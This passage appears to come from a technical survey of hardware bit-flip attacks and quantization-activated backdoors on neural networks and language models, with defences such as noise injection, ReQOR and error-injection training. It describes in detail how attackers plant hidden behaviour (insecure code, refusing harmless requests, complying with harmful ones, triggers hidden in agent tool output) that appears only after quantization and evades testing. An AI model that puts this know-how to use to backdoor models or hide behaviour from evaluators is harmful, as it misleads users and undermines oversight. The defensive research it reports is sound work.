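The other three methods found at most 12 such bits in any image-and-text model. Drops of at least 50 percent therefore carry over for some combinations of model and method, but far from all. The study suggests that Gemma-2-2B may resist better because its outlier channels differ, but didn't test this.

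Some flips hardly lower accuracy but make the model repeat one answer too often. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the 64 bits found by progressive bit search made the model give the same answer, usually A, to more than half of the questions, while accuracy fell by less than 10 percent. Counting how often each answer occurs would reveal such a flip sooner than measuring accuracy.

These results are compatible with *SBFA*, because an attacker needs only one damaging bit and, with a copy of the model, can test the listed bits in software and discard the harmless ones before hammering any memory. If most of the listed bits are harmless, the testing takes more computing time.

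### Fluent errors, planted answers and endless output

Xu and colleagues designed an attack to ruin a language model's answers while keeping its text readable. Most attacks that ruin a model make it produce gibberish, which users notice at once. Their search selects bit flips that lower the probability of the content words in the model's correct answers, and it penalizes any rise in perplexity. Fifty flips in an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K score from 65.7 to 7.6 percent and raised its perplexity from 19.5 to 60.4. An earlier attack with the same number of flips raised perplexity to about 550,000.

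The altered model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the world's tallest mountain, a plausible answer that is correct if height is measured from the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water, it gave a rambling answer that included a hope for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C".

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how natural the answers to the GSM8K problems sounded, and the average fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. But they told GPT-4o to be very lenient, to ignore whether the text was coherent in context, and to give 60 to 80 points even to sentences that might be meaningless. A score of 63 therefore shows that the output is recognizable language, but not that a user would find the answers convincing.

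In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues choose the false answer in advance. Their search raises the probability of the chosen words and avoids flips that do much harm on unrelated material. Between 3 and 14 flips made each of three models give false answers about both the first US president and the highest mountain. Plausible falsehoods took fewer flips. In Qwen3-8B, one flip was enough to make the model name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first, but "Sakiko", a Japanese name unrelated to the question, took eight. Making the model give unrelated names for both the president and the mountain took 32.

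The attack was meant to be precise, but it had large side effects. After four flips, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B still solved 81 percent of the GSM8K problems but scored only 48 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured 70.9 percent on TriviaQA for the intact 8-bit model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36 percent after the attack, compared with 74.8 percent before. The two teams may have run the test differently, but gaps of this size suggest that planting one false fact disturbs others. Two questions are also little evidence of how reliably the attack works.

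The attack still worked when it was limited to the layers before the last one. It needed 5 bit flips with bfloat16 weights and 17 with 8-bit weights, compared with 3 and 4 when it was limited to the last layer.

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted attacks to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. According to *Rotated Robustness*, the flips can influence which tools an agent uses. Bit flips can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

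The Groundhog attack, published in August 2026, raises the customer's bill by lengthening the answers of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts. In each layer, a small component called the router scores the experts for every token and activates those with the highest scores. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, uses 4 of 32. Lin and colleagues found that certain experts are far more active when the model is about to produce the token that ends an answer. Flipping about three router bits per expert lowers the scores of those experts, so the router rarely activates them and the model keeps generating text.

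They tested this on four models and cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. With the larger of their two selections of experts, the flips had these effects:

| Model | Experts suppressed | Increase in answer length, range over four tasks | Accuracy in classifying news stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 48% to 4,990% | 84% → 80% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 21% to 222% | 86% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 3,040% to 46,400% | 81% → 16% |
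| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 177% to 556% | 80% → 79% |

The highest percentages come from tasks with very short answers. If the right answer is one word, a model that writes until it reaches the output limit increases its output by about 100,000 percent. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also lost its ability to write, with perplexity in the millions on two of the tasks. A customer would soon stop using it, which would defeat the attacker's aim of running up the bill. Mixtral and GPT-OSS suit that aim better because they write too much but still classify news stories almost as well as before.

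The average increase of 5,912 percent in the paper's abstract comes from switching the experts off by hand, without any bit flips. The results for the hidden reasoning of two models and for a coding agent, whose plans became almost seven times as long in total, come from the same method.

Xu and colleagues expect mixture-of-experts models to be harder to attack in practice, because software may move experts in and out of memory while the model runs. The router is probably more exposed than the experts, because every token passes through it and it has to stay available.

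### An attack that claims to need no gradients, data or weights

Most of the attacks on language models described so far need a copy of the model, and many also calculate its gradients. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, claim to do without knowledge of gradients, data or weights. Their method first finds the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, which is a sign of outliers. Within that layer it ranks each weight by

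importance = size of the weight × overall size of the inputs it multiplies

The attack then flips the top bit of the highest-ranked weights, one at a time, and keeps the flips that work. In four models with 4-bit weights, 1 to 24 flips lowered MMLU accuracy to between 22.9 and 24.7 percent, about the level of guessing. Models with 8-bit weights needed at most 16 flips.

The claim about gradients holds, and the team estimates that this halves the memory the search needs. The claim about data holds in a narrower sense, because the method uses a public set of questions instead of the victim's data. Four different public sets led to nearly the same weights. A version that forces the model to choose a particular answer needs test data.

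The claim about weights is much weaker. The importance formula contains the weights, so the attacker needs a full public model with the same architecture as the victim's. In the experiments, the victims were also public models, and the attacker's copy had the same weights. Almalky and colleagues say the vulnerable positions stay the same after fine-tuning, but they didn't attack a fine-tuned model. Two models with the same architecture that were trained separately would have no reason to share vulnerable positions, because training can put the same function in different channels.

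The November 2026 study is a partial test, because it included this method among its five and its image-and-text models have different weights from their base models. Of the 64 bits the method chose in Llama-2-7B, flipping any one of four removed at least half of the accuracy in each of the three models built on that base. One bit did so in the Mistral family, and none did in the Gemma family. Vulnerable positions can therefore survive further training, but a single flip chosen this way seldom does serious damage. Almalky and colleagues have shown an attack on models whose public ancestor the attacker can study, but not on a model with unknown weights.

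### Which flips were physical

Most of these results come from software that edited the weights directly: those of *SBFA*, the November 2026 study, *Rotated Robustness* and the attacks by Xu, Almalky and Lin and their colleagues. Lin and colleagues list the lack of a hardware demonstration as a limitation. None of the teams flipped bits in a language model's weights in the memory of a graphics card, where large models usually run, although attacks on other data have shown that such flips are possible.

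Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer for *TFL*, following the method of *DeepHammer* on a desktop computer with two DDR3 modules. They found about 5.5 million bits that could flip, or one in 12,500. They also tried a DDR4 module. However, they report no separate success rate for the physical attack. The two DDR3 modules hold 8 gigabytes in total. An 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes in bfloat16 or about 8 with 8-bit weights, and the operating system also needs memory, so the computer could have held only part of such a model in memory at once. That might still be enough for the main version of the attack, which changes only the last layer.

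In the boldest hardware claim, Yan and colleagues report that they could flip a chosen bit of a 1.5-billion-weight model in about 32 seconds, every time, and that the flip cut the model's accuracy from 73.5 percent to zero. They don't name the memory they attacked, and their attack rate is hard to reconcile with how Rowhammer works. At most about 480 accesses per second would allow only a few dozen between two memory refreshes, while known attacks need thousands. They may be counting bursts of accesses instead of single ones. Until someone repeats the experiment on named hardware, their result is weak evidence that an attacker can hit one chosen bit of a language model this quickly.

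## Attacks that quantization switches on or makes easier

An attacker can also make a model misbehave without causing a hardware fault, by publishing weights that work well until someone quantizes them. The user downloads the full-precision model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and converts it to 8-bit or 4-bit weights so it fits on a phone or home computer. The converted model behaves as the attacker planned. The attacker needs to know how popular quantization software rounds weights, which is public information, but doesn't need access to the user's machine.

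### Changing a weight without changing its stored value

Take a group of 4-bit weights whose largest magnitude is 0.7, which gives a scale of 0.1. The quantizer stores every weight from 0.25 to 0.35 as the integer 3, and the quantized model reads it back as 0.3. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 differ at full precision but are identical after quantization. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Train the bad behaviour into the model and check that it survives quantization. Suppose one weight ends up at 0.27, so its stored integer is 3.
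2. Calculate the interval of values that would give each weight the same stored integer. For this weight, it runs from 0.25 to 0.35.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again. Whenever a training step pushes a weight out of its interval, move it back to the nearest edge.

The weight may finish at 0.34, which helps the full-precision model behave well, but its stored integer is still 3. Every other weight also keeps its integer, so quantizing the repaired model reproduces the bad model from step 1 exactly. Step 3 is projected gradient descent, which lowers the loss. Stutz and colleagues chose bit flips with the version that raises it.

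No weight in this group can move by more than 0.1, but a layer adds up thousands of products. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs of 0.1 each, moving all its weights by 0.04 in the same direction changes its output by 4. Unlike a bit-flip attack, which makes a few large changes, this attack makes many small ones whose effects add up.

The scale has to stay the same too. If the repair raised the largest weight from 0.7 to 0.77, the scale would become 0.11, and a weight of 0.26 would be stored as 2 instead of 3. The attacker prevents this by freezing the largest weight in each group. In experiments, the intervals have usually left enough room for a well-behaved model, but this isn't guaranteed.

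### Early attacks on image classifiers

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) replaces intervals with a loss that rewards correct answers from the full-precision network and wrong answers from its quantized versions. A ResNet18 trained this way had 93.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at full precision and 10.0 percent, or chance, with 8-bit weights. An ordinary ResNet18 lost no accuracy at 8 bits. The attack could also target a single class, whose accuracy fell from 98.9 percent to zero while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 92 percent.

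The direction of the changes matters more than their size. When Hong and colleagues added random noise of the same size as the attack's changes to 40 ordinary networks, quantizing them lowered accuracy by 13 percent at most.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, tried joint training and found it unstable, so they developed the interval method. They attacked TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running networks on phones and small devices. Both teams planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks that appear only after quantization:

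| Training method | Network | Accuracy, full precision → 8-bit | Backdoor success, full precision → 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | VGG16 | 85.7% → 85.7% | 29.3% → 30.8% |
| Joint | ResNet18 | 93.3% → 91.4% | 11.3% → 99.2% |
| Joint | MobileNetV2 | 92.3% → 91.2% | 9.2% → 96.6% |
| Intervals | VGG16 | 92.4% → 92.1% | 0.8% → 99.4% |
| Intervals | ResNet18 | 93.9% → 93.5% | 0.6% → 99.7% |
| Intervals | ResNet50 | 94.2% → 93.8% | 0.5% → 99.8% |

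Joint training failed on VGG16 at 8 bits, but the same backdoor worked 96.2 percent of the time at 4 bits, where rounding changes the weights more. The interval method succeeded at least 98.8 percent of the time in all nine network-dataset combinations that Ma and colleagues tried.

After the attack was reported to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not stop it, because the cause is the general practice of quantizing a network after training.

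### Language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, brought the interval method to language models. They targeted three formats that users commonly apply themselves: LLM.int8(), which uses 8-bit integers, and NF4 and FP4, which use unevenly spaced 4-bit levels. Each interval ends halfway to the neighbouring levels:

lower end = scale × (level below + own level) / 2

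upper end = scale × (own level + level above) / 2

To attack all three formats with one model, they kept each weight inside the overlap of its three intervals. The table gives the share of answers that showed each behaviour, and the ranges cover the three formats:

| Model | Behaviour measured | Original model | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | code without a detected security flaw | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
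| Phi-2 | code without a detected security flaw | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma-2B | refusing harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Gemma-2B | mentioning McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |

At full precision, the two attacked coding models wrote safer code than the originals, which would give a user a reason to choose them. The code tests covered only four kinds of flaw in Python programs, the same four used in the attack's training. The attack was also hard to detect from scores on general ability. The attacked Phi-2 scored 53.8 percent on MMLU at full precision and 49 to 51 percent after quantization, a loss that a user could easily attribute to rounding.

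When Egashira and colleagues repaired StarCoder-1B without the intervals, the repair carried over to the quantized model and the attack disappeared. With the intervals, the full-precision model produced safe code at least 53 percentage points more often than any quantized version. Large weights help the attacker because they increase the quantization scale, which widens the intervals. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1B and intervals almost twice as wide, and its gap in safe code between the full-precision and quantized models reached 80 percentage points.

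### Formats that choose their scales by optimization

The 2024 study left out formats that search for the best scale, including the k-quants in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama. K-quants store weights in 2 to 6 bits. For each block of 16 or 32 weights, the software tries several scales and offsets and keeps those with the smallest total rounding error. Every weight in the block can influence this choice, so freezing the largest one doesn't keep the scale constant, and moving one weight can shift the intervals of the others. An attacker therefore can't calculate exact intervals, which made these formats look safer.

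Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that approximate intervals are enough. They let each weight move only between its own value and the value the quantized model would read back. For example, a weight of 0.27 that reads back as 0.30 may take any value between the two. Moving a weight toward its read-back value reduces the rounding error, so the best scale tends to stay the same. They also froze the largest and smallest weight in each block, and the blocks that determine how the software rounds the scales. These measures preserve most, but not all, of the stored values.

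When attacked Llama-3.1-8B was quantized to a common 4-bit k-quant format, the share of code without a detected flaw fell from 99.9 to 20.0 percent, and the share of responses mentioning McDonald's rose from 0.6 to 86.9 percent. The attack could work in a single model for nine k-quant formats at once, although the share mentioning McDonald's then ranged from 24 to 86 percent. Safety training didn't prevent the attack, as an attacked Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8 percent of harmful requests at full precision and 94 percent after quantization.

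People who run k-quant models often download versions that volunteers have already quantized and uploaded. An honest volunteer who converts a popular model can therefore activate the attack for everyone who downloads the converted file.

The same method worked less well on formats that use sample text to guide the rounding. With GPTQ, one such format, only 1.1 percent of answers mentioned McDonald's, but the share of safe code still fell from 96.0 to 42.6 percent.

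The attack in *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, May 2026) overcame this resistance too. It adds a few very large weights, or outliers, to chosen blocks. Adding a weight of 14 to the 4-bit group from the earlier example raises the scale from 0.1 to 2, so every weight smaller than 1 rounds to zero. The attacker can thus choose which blocks quantization will wipe out and prepare a model that behaves well with those weights and badly without them. The attack works on GPTQ, AWQ (another widely used format), and the I-quants in GGUF, which also use sample text.

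*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) improves the interval method by changing the training in both the injection and the repair. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested both this attack and the 2024 one on Gemma-2-2B. The newer attack made the quantized model refuse every harmless request in the test, while the older one made it refuse 11 percent.

*AGENTQ* (2026) adds an input trigger, so the attack on a tool-using agent needs both quantization and a particular input. With the trigger hidden in text a tool returned, a quantized Qwen3.5-9B misbehaved in 30 of 30 trials. It never misbehaved without the trigger, nor did the full-precision model with it.

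### One scale factor controls many weights

An attacker who does use bit flips can also target the shared scale after quantization. Suppose the scale of 0.1 is stored in 32-bit floating point. Its exponent field holds 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the lowest exponent bit halves the scale and with it every weight in the group. Flipping the exponent bit worth 4 raises the scale to 1.6, which makes every weight 16 times as large. Flipping the sign bit reverses the sign of every weight. The attacker would have to change nearly every stored integer separately to get the same effects without changing the scale.

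Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, used this to plant backdoors in quantized vision transformers, which are image classifiers built much like language models. Their search picks critical bits in the scale factors that are at least 4 kilobytes apart, so that no memory page needs more than one flip. With 50 flips, the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time on all five architectures, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80 percent. Their attack needed an eighth to a twentieth as many flips to match the best earlier attack.

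A model has far fewer scale factors than weights, so an attacker has fewer places to match with weak memory cells. This may not matter much to an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. Abumandour and colleagues designed CoarseHammer, an attack that targets the high-precision numbers in a quantized network, such as biases, and can use a flip in any of their bits. It needs no data and succeeded in up to 98.7 percent of runs. In four quantized language models, flips in the high-precision numbers also did more damage than flips in the quantized weights.

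The scales are also few enough to protect with little extra memory. In MXFP4, they take up 8 of every 136 bits, so storing two spare copies of each and taking a majority vote would use about 12 percent more memory.

### Noise, retraining and repair

The simplest defence against an attack that quantization activates is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing, so that some of them round to different integers from those the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues found that, in Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of safe code after 8-bit quantization from 18.5 to 97.5 percent without reducing coding ability. A tenth as much noise raised the safe share only to 32.6 percent, and ten times as much cut the quantized model's score on a coding test from 44 to 14 percent.

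The right amount of noise varies between models. In the 2025 study, 0.0001 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.001 made the model noticeably worse. The researchers found these values by measuring how well the attack still worked, and a user can't measure that without knowing what the attack does. Noise also failed against joint training, where the backdoor in the 8-bit ResNet18 still worked 98 percent of the time.

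Retraining the whole network on a little clean data removed that backdoor. But when Hong and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a sabotaged network for a new task, its accuracy still fell from about 74 percent at full precision to between 20 and 24 percent after quantization. Some later attacks on language models survive further training, and many users who quantize a model lack the computing power to retrain it.

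Newer defences either change how the weights are rounded or correct the result. QVec, the method in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), calculates how far quantization would shift each weight, then moves the weight part of that distance in the opposite direction before quantizing. For example, if a weight of 0.34 would round down to 0.3, QVec might first raise it to 0.352, so that it rounds up to 0.4. QuantGuard uses gradients to choose whether each weight rounds up or down.

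Seo and colleagues' defence, ReQOR, does not change the stored integers. For each layer, it feeds the same inputs to the full-precision and quantized versions, finds the directions in which their outputs differ most, and stores a small correction that restores the full-precision output in those directions. It needs 50 harmless prompts and no knowledge of the attack.

Seo and colleagues tested these defences on four small language models against three interval attacks, each with three kinds of bad behaviour. They also tested them against the outlier attack:

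| Defence | Interval attacks: highest success rate left | Outlier attack: average success rate left | Change in MMLU score with interval attacks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.2% | none |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 6.2% | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 69.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 11.8% | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
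| ReQOR, all directions found | 11.3% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

Noise, QVec and QuantGuard do little against outliers, probably because they only change weights slightly or change which neighbouring level a weight rounds to. If an outlier has made the quantization steps 20 times as large, the other weights still round to zero after a small change. ReQOR can restore what those weights contributed. With 32 directions per layer, it increased the average model's memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gigabytes, but restoring all the directions increased it to 4.90 gigabytes, which lost much of the memory saved by quantization.

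ReQOR learns its corrections from harmless prompts, so an attacker might design a model whose two versions hardly differ on such prompts. Seo and colleagues didn't test this. An attack with an input trigger, like the one in *AGENTQ*, could already produce such a model.

### Testing the quantized model

Users can also test the quantized model they will run. Both studies by Egashira and colleagues measured the bad behaviour in quantized models, where it was frequent enough for anyone looking for it to notice. The 2024 study recommends that model-sharing sites run such tests, and *AGENTQ* advises comparing the full-precision model with its quantized version under every setting and investigating any difference.

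This works best for behaviour that appears without a trigger. Otherwise the tester also has to find the trigger, and the tools for that are unreliable on quantized networks. Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct triggers, on nine backdoored 8-bit networks, and it flagged only four. Two other detectors they tried failed altogether on quantized networks because they were built for floating-point weights.

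The test also has to use the running system's exact settings. *AGENTQ* describes two servers that loaded identical files and differed only in whether they quantized the weights on loading. One behaved normally and the other carried out the attack, so checking the file would not have told them apart.

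## Training with errors injected into the weights

A developer can train a network to tolerate errors in its weights by injecting errors during training. Training then favours weights that still give the right answer when some bits are wrong, and the method adds no overhead when the finished network runs. Stutz and colleagues developed the most thorough version of this method, originally to save energy rather than to improve security. Lowering a memory's supply voltage saves energy but raises the bit error rate exponentially. A network that tolerates errors in 1 percent of its bits lets the memory use about 30 percent less energy. The first version of the work, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), dealt only with random errors. The 2021 version added bit flips chosen by an attacker.

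### How the training works

Random bit error training, or RandBET, changes each training step as follows:

1. Quantize the current weights exactly as the finished network will store them.
2. Run a batch of images through the network with these weights and calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Flip every stored bit with probability p, convert the integers back to weights, and calculate the gradient again on the same images.
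4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update a full-precision copy of the weights, which contains no flips.

In the earlier example, an 8-bit layer with a scale of 0.01 stores the weight 0.37 as 37. If step 3 flips the top bit, the second run uses −0.91. If the gradient is 0.02 in the clean run and −0.06 in the corrupted one, and the learning rate is 0.05, the new weight is 0.37 − 0.05 × (0.02 − 0.06) = 0.372. The quantizer still stores 37, but the full-precision copy keeps the 0.002 increase, and several such increases will change the integer.

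The training objective is

minimize the average of: loss(quantized weights) + loss(quantized weights after random flips at rate p)

The first term keeps the network accurate when no bits flip, and it stabilizes training. Injecting errors from the start can stop the network from learning at all, so Stutz and colleagues wait to inject them until the ordinary loss on CIFAR-10 has fallen below 1.75, compared with 2.3 for a network that guesses among the ten classes. Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

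Adversarial bit error training, or AdvBET, replaces the random flips with the worst ones a search can find:

minimize the average of: the highest loss over all sets of at most ε flips, with no more than one per weight

The search is the projected-gradient attack described earlier, cut to ten rounds. Each training step therefore needs about 11 gradient calculations, ten for the attack and one for the update. AdvBET has no separate term for the intact weights. The loss on attacked weights can be 10 or 100 times the ordinary loss, so the training program has to limit the size of the gradients. AdvBET is also hard to tune, because small changes in the attack's settings can ruin the training.

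### Storing the same weights in a safer way

Some protection comes from the number format alone. Stutz and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without any injected errors and changed only how they turned weights into 8-bit integers. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the last two columns give the robust test error, which is the share of test images the network gets wrong after random flips:

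| 8-bit scheme | Error with no flips | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network, centred on zero | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range from the layer's smallest to its largest weight | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

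Nobody would notice these differences by testing intact networks, whose errors all lie within about 0.3 points of each other.

Using a separate range for each layer helps most. With one range for the whole network, the layer with the largest weights determines how much flipping the top bit changes a weight in every other layer.

Rounding matters because common software drops the fraction when it converts a number to an integer, so 3.9 becomes 3. The network learns to compensate for this during training, but becomes more fragile when bits flip. The effect is far larger with 4-bit weights, where the steps between values are bigger. At a bit error rate of 0.5 percent, a 4-bit network without proper rounding had 90.36 percent error, which is chance level, and one with proper rounding had 7.71 percent. Both networks also had the clipped weights described below.

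The gain from unsigned integers is harder to explain. Stutz and colleagues attribute it to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight once the range is off-centre. But by their own formulas, a top-bit flip has the same effect in both formats. The unsigned format adds 127 to every integer, so a weight stored as 42 in the signed format is stored as 169 in the unsigned one. Flipping the top bit changes the signed 42 to −86 and the unsigned 169 to 41, which represent the same weight. The gain may come from how dropping the fraction interacts with the two formats, or from chance differences between training runs.

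### Why small weights help

Weight clipping limits every weight to a small range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, after each training step. Smaller jumps from bit flips can't fully explain why clipping works. If a developer divides all the weights in a layer by ten, the quantization scale also shrinks by ten, and a flip that moved a weight from 0.37 to −0.91 now moves it from 0.037 to −0.091. The flip still does as much damage as before, because most classifiers give the same answer when all their weights shrink together.

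Clipping helps because the network is still trained to give confident answers. The usual loss falls as the score of the correct class rises further above the others, and a network with small weights can produce a large score only by adding up many of them. Suppose a neuron has to output 10 and all its inputs are 1. Without clipping, it can use ten weights of 1.0. If 1.0 is also the largest value a stored weight can take, flipping the top bit of one weight changes it to about zero and removes a tenth of the output. If clipping lowers that maximum to 0.1, the neuron needs a hundred weights, and the same flip removes only a hundredth.

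Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways, both at a bit error rate of 1 percent. Enlarging a clipped network's weights to the range of an unclipped network's barely changed its robust error, which went from 8.93 to 9.20 percent. Shrinking the unclipped network's weights to the clipped range raised its robust error from 32.05 to 88.71 percent. The same table lists an error of 78.47 percent for the enlarged network at a tenth of that bit error rate, which is inconsistent with the 9.20 percent figure and probably a misprint.

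In the other test, they trained a clipped network to be less confident, giving the correct class a probability of 90 percent instead of 100, a common technique called label smoothing. This raised the robust error from 13.08 to 29.40 percent, almost as high as without clipping. This result is the more convincing one because the weight limit was the same in both networks.

The signal-to-noise ratio, which rescaling can't change, supports the same conclusion. At an error rate of 1 percent, clipping to 0.1 raised it from −0.7 to 2.3 decibels, so the noise power halved relative to the weights.

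Tighter limits eventually reduced accuracy. A limit of 0.15 left the error on intact weights almost unchanged at 4.42 percent, a limit of 0.05 raised it to 5.44 percent, and a limit of 0.025 raised it to 7.10 percent because the network could no longer reach high confidence. With 1 percent of bits flipped, the error was also higher at a limit of 0.025 (8.18 percent) than at 0.05 (7.18 percent). Setting a separate limit for each layer lowered it to about 6.5 percent and kept the error on intact weights below 5 percent. Two other standard ways of restraining a network did much worse. In an unclipped network, weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, raised the error with flipped bits from 32.05 to 37.58 percent, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered it only to 26.92 percent.

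### Results against random errors

The next table adds the three measures together for 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks. RandBET used an error rate of 1 percent during training:

| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer quantization only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Clipping to 0.1 | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| Clipping to 0.1 and RandBET | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
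| Clipping by layer | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| Clipping by layer and RandBET | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Clipping provides most of the robustness and adds almost no computation to training. RandBET helps more when errors are more frequent and when networks are bigger. In a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million weights, flipping 1.5 percent of the bits gave 90.98 percent error without protection, 36.39 percent with clipping, and 11.27 percent with both clipping and RandBET. RandBET is less effective without clipping because it leaves a few weights much larger than the rest, which widens the quantization range.

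With 4-bit weights, layer-by-layer clipping and RandBET together gave 4.83 percent error on intact weights and 6.65 percent with 1 percent of bits flipped. Stutz and colleagues report energy savings of 20 percent with 8-bit weights, for an accuracy loss of under 0.8 points, and 30 percent with 4-bit weights, for a loss of under 2 points.

The injected bit flips have to differ at every training step. Earlier engineers had measured which cells of a particular chip fail and trained the network on that fixed pattern. When Stutz and colleagues tried this with a pattern covering 2.5 percent of the bits, the network had 7.87 percent error on that pattern. When they removed more than half of the flips, leaving 1 percent of the bits flipped, the error rose to 14.14 percent. The network had apparently come to depend on the wrong values. A version with clipped weights had 7.41 percent error on its own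 pattern and 61.59 percent on random ones. A defender who trains a network around the weak cells of one memory chip therefore risks making it less accurate on any other.

Networks trained with RandBET tolerated bit errors from real chips. On one chip, most of the errors turned a 0 into a 1 and lined up in columns, so they could hit the top bits of many weights at once. At a bit error rate of about 1.08 percent on this chip, a network trained on uniformly random bit flips had 7.34 percent error.

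Batch normalization makes a network more vulnerable to bit flips than group normalization does. With weights clipped to 0.1 and 1 percent of bits flipped, the error was 18.32 percent with batch normalization and 8.93 percent with group normalization. Batch normalization relies on stored averages that describe the intact network. When Stutz and colleagues recalculated these averages during testing, the error of an unclipped network with 0.5 percent of its bits flipped fell from 52.52 to 9.63 percent. Most of the error therefore comes from the outdated averages rather than directly from the corrupted weights.

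Applying RandBET only to the weights doesn't protect the other numbers a chip stores. A network trained this way still misclassified about 22 percent of images when 0.5 percent of the input bits had errors. Training with flips in the weights, inputs and intermediate results at once reduced such losses in accuracy, but roughly doubled the error rate on a chip without bit errors, from 4.62 to 9.16 percent.

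### Results against chosen flips

The next table gives the worst result from the 80 runs of the projected-gradient attack on each CIFAR-10 network of 5.5 million 8-bit weights. Clipping here is to 0.05, RandBET used an error rate of 2 percent, and AdvBET trained on up to 160 flips:

| CIFAR-10 training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer quantization only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
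| Clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and RandBET | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and AdvBET | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

The full method cuts the error after 320 chosen bit flips from above 90 percent to 26.22 percent, but it lowers accuracy on intact weights by 0.65 points. *DeepHammer* ruined every 8-bit network it attacked with 24 flips or fewer, so resistance to hundreds of flips would be a real obstacle for an attacker. Even so, a classifier whose error rises from 5.5 to 26 percent is much less useful.

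The safer quantization that worked well against random errors gives no protection against adversarial bit flips. AdvBET, which takes several times as much computation to train as RandBET, beats RandBET by almost eight points at 320 flips but is slightly worse at 160 and 480. Stutz and colleagues were surprised that training on random bit errors protects against adversarial ones, because training a classifier on images with random noise generally doesn't protect it from adversarial examples.

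Their explanation is the number of flips. At an error rate of 2 percent, RandBET flips about 880,000 bits in each training step, and 110,000 of them are the most significant bits of their weights. The attacker flips at most 640. A network that has to keep working when one weight in fifty has a wrong most significant bit can't rely heavily on any small group of weights, and attackers look for such groups. With adversarial examples, by comparison, the random noise is no larger than the attacker's change, so it prepares the network far less well.

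AdvBET also trained against a weak attack. The network learned badly with more than 160 flips, so Stutz and colleagues stopped there. The stronger version of their attack pushes all images towards one class, and running it for every class in every step would have taken too long, so the CIFAR-10 network trained against the weaker, untargeted version. Restricting the final attack to particular layers gives an idea of what this training missed. On the clipped network, 320 flips in the first layer produced 60.76 percent error, which AdvBET reduced to 12.33 percent. With flips in the last layer, AdvBET only reduced the error from 35.86 to 26.22 percent, and its headline figure comes from this last-layer attack.

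A better opponent did help on the simpler MNIST digits, where one version of AdvBET attacked towards a random class in each step. The next table shows those results and the ones for TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs:

| Dataset and training | No flips | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, safer quantization only | 0.37% | 91.08% | 91.08% | 91.08% | 91.08% |
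| MNIST, clipping | 0.38% | 85.09% | 88.81% | 90.11% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, clipping and RandBET | 0.39% | 10.13% | 69.90% | 81.16% | 81.94% |
| MNIST, clipping and AdvBET | 0.31% | 11.58% | 28.34% | 41.66% | 71.16% |
| MNIST, clipping and AdvBET with random target class | 0.36% | 10.10% | 19.44% | 31.23% | 51.01% |
| TinyImageNet, safer quantization only | 36.77% | 99.70% | 99.78% | 99.78% | 99.78% |
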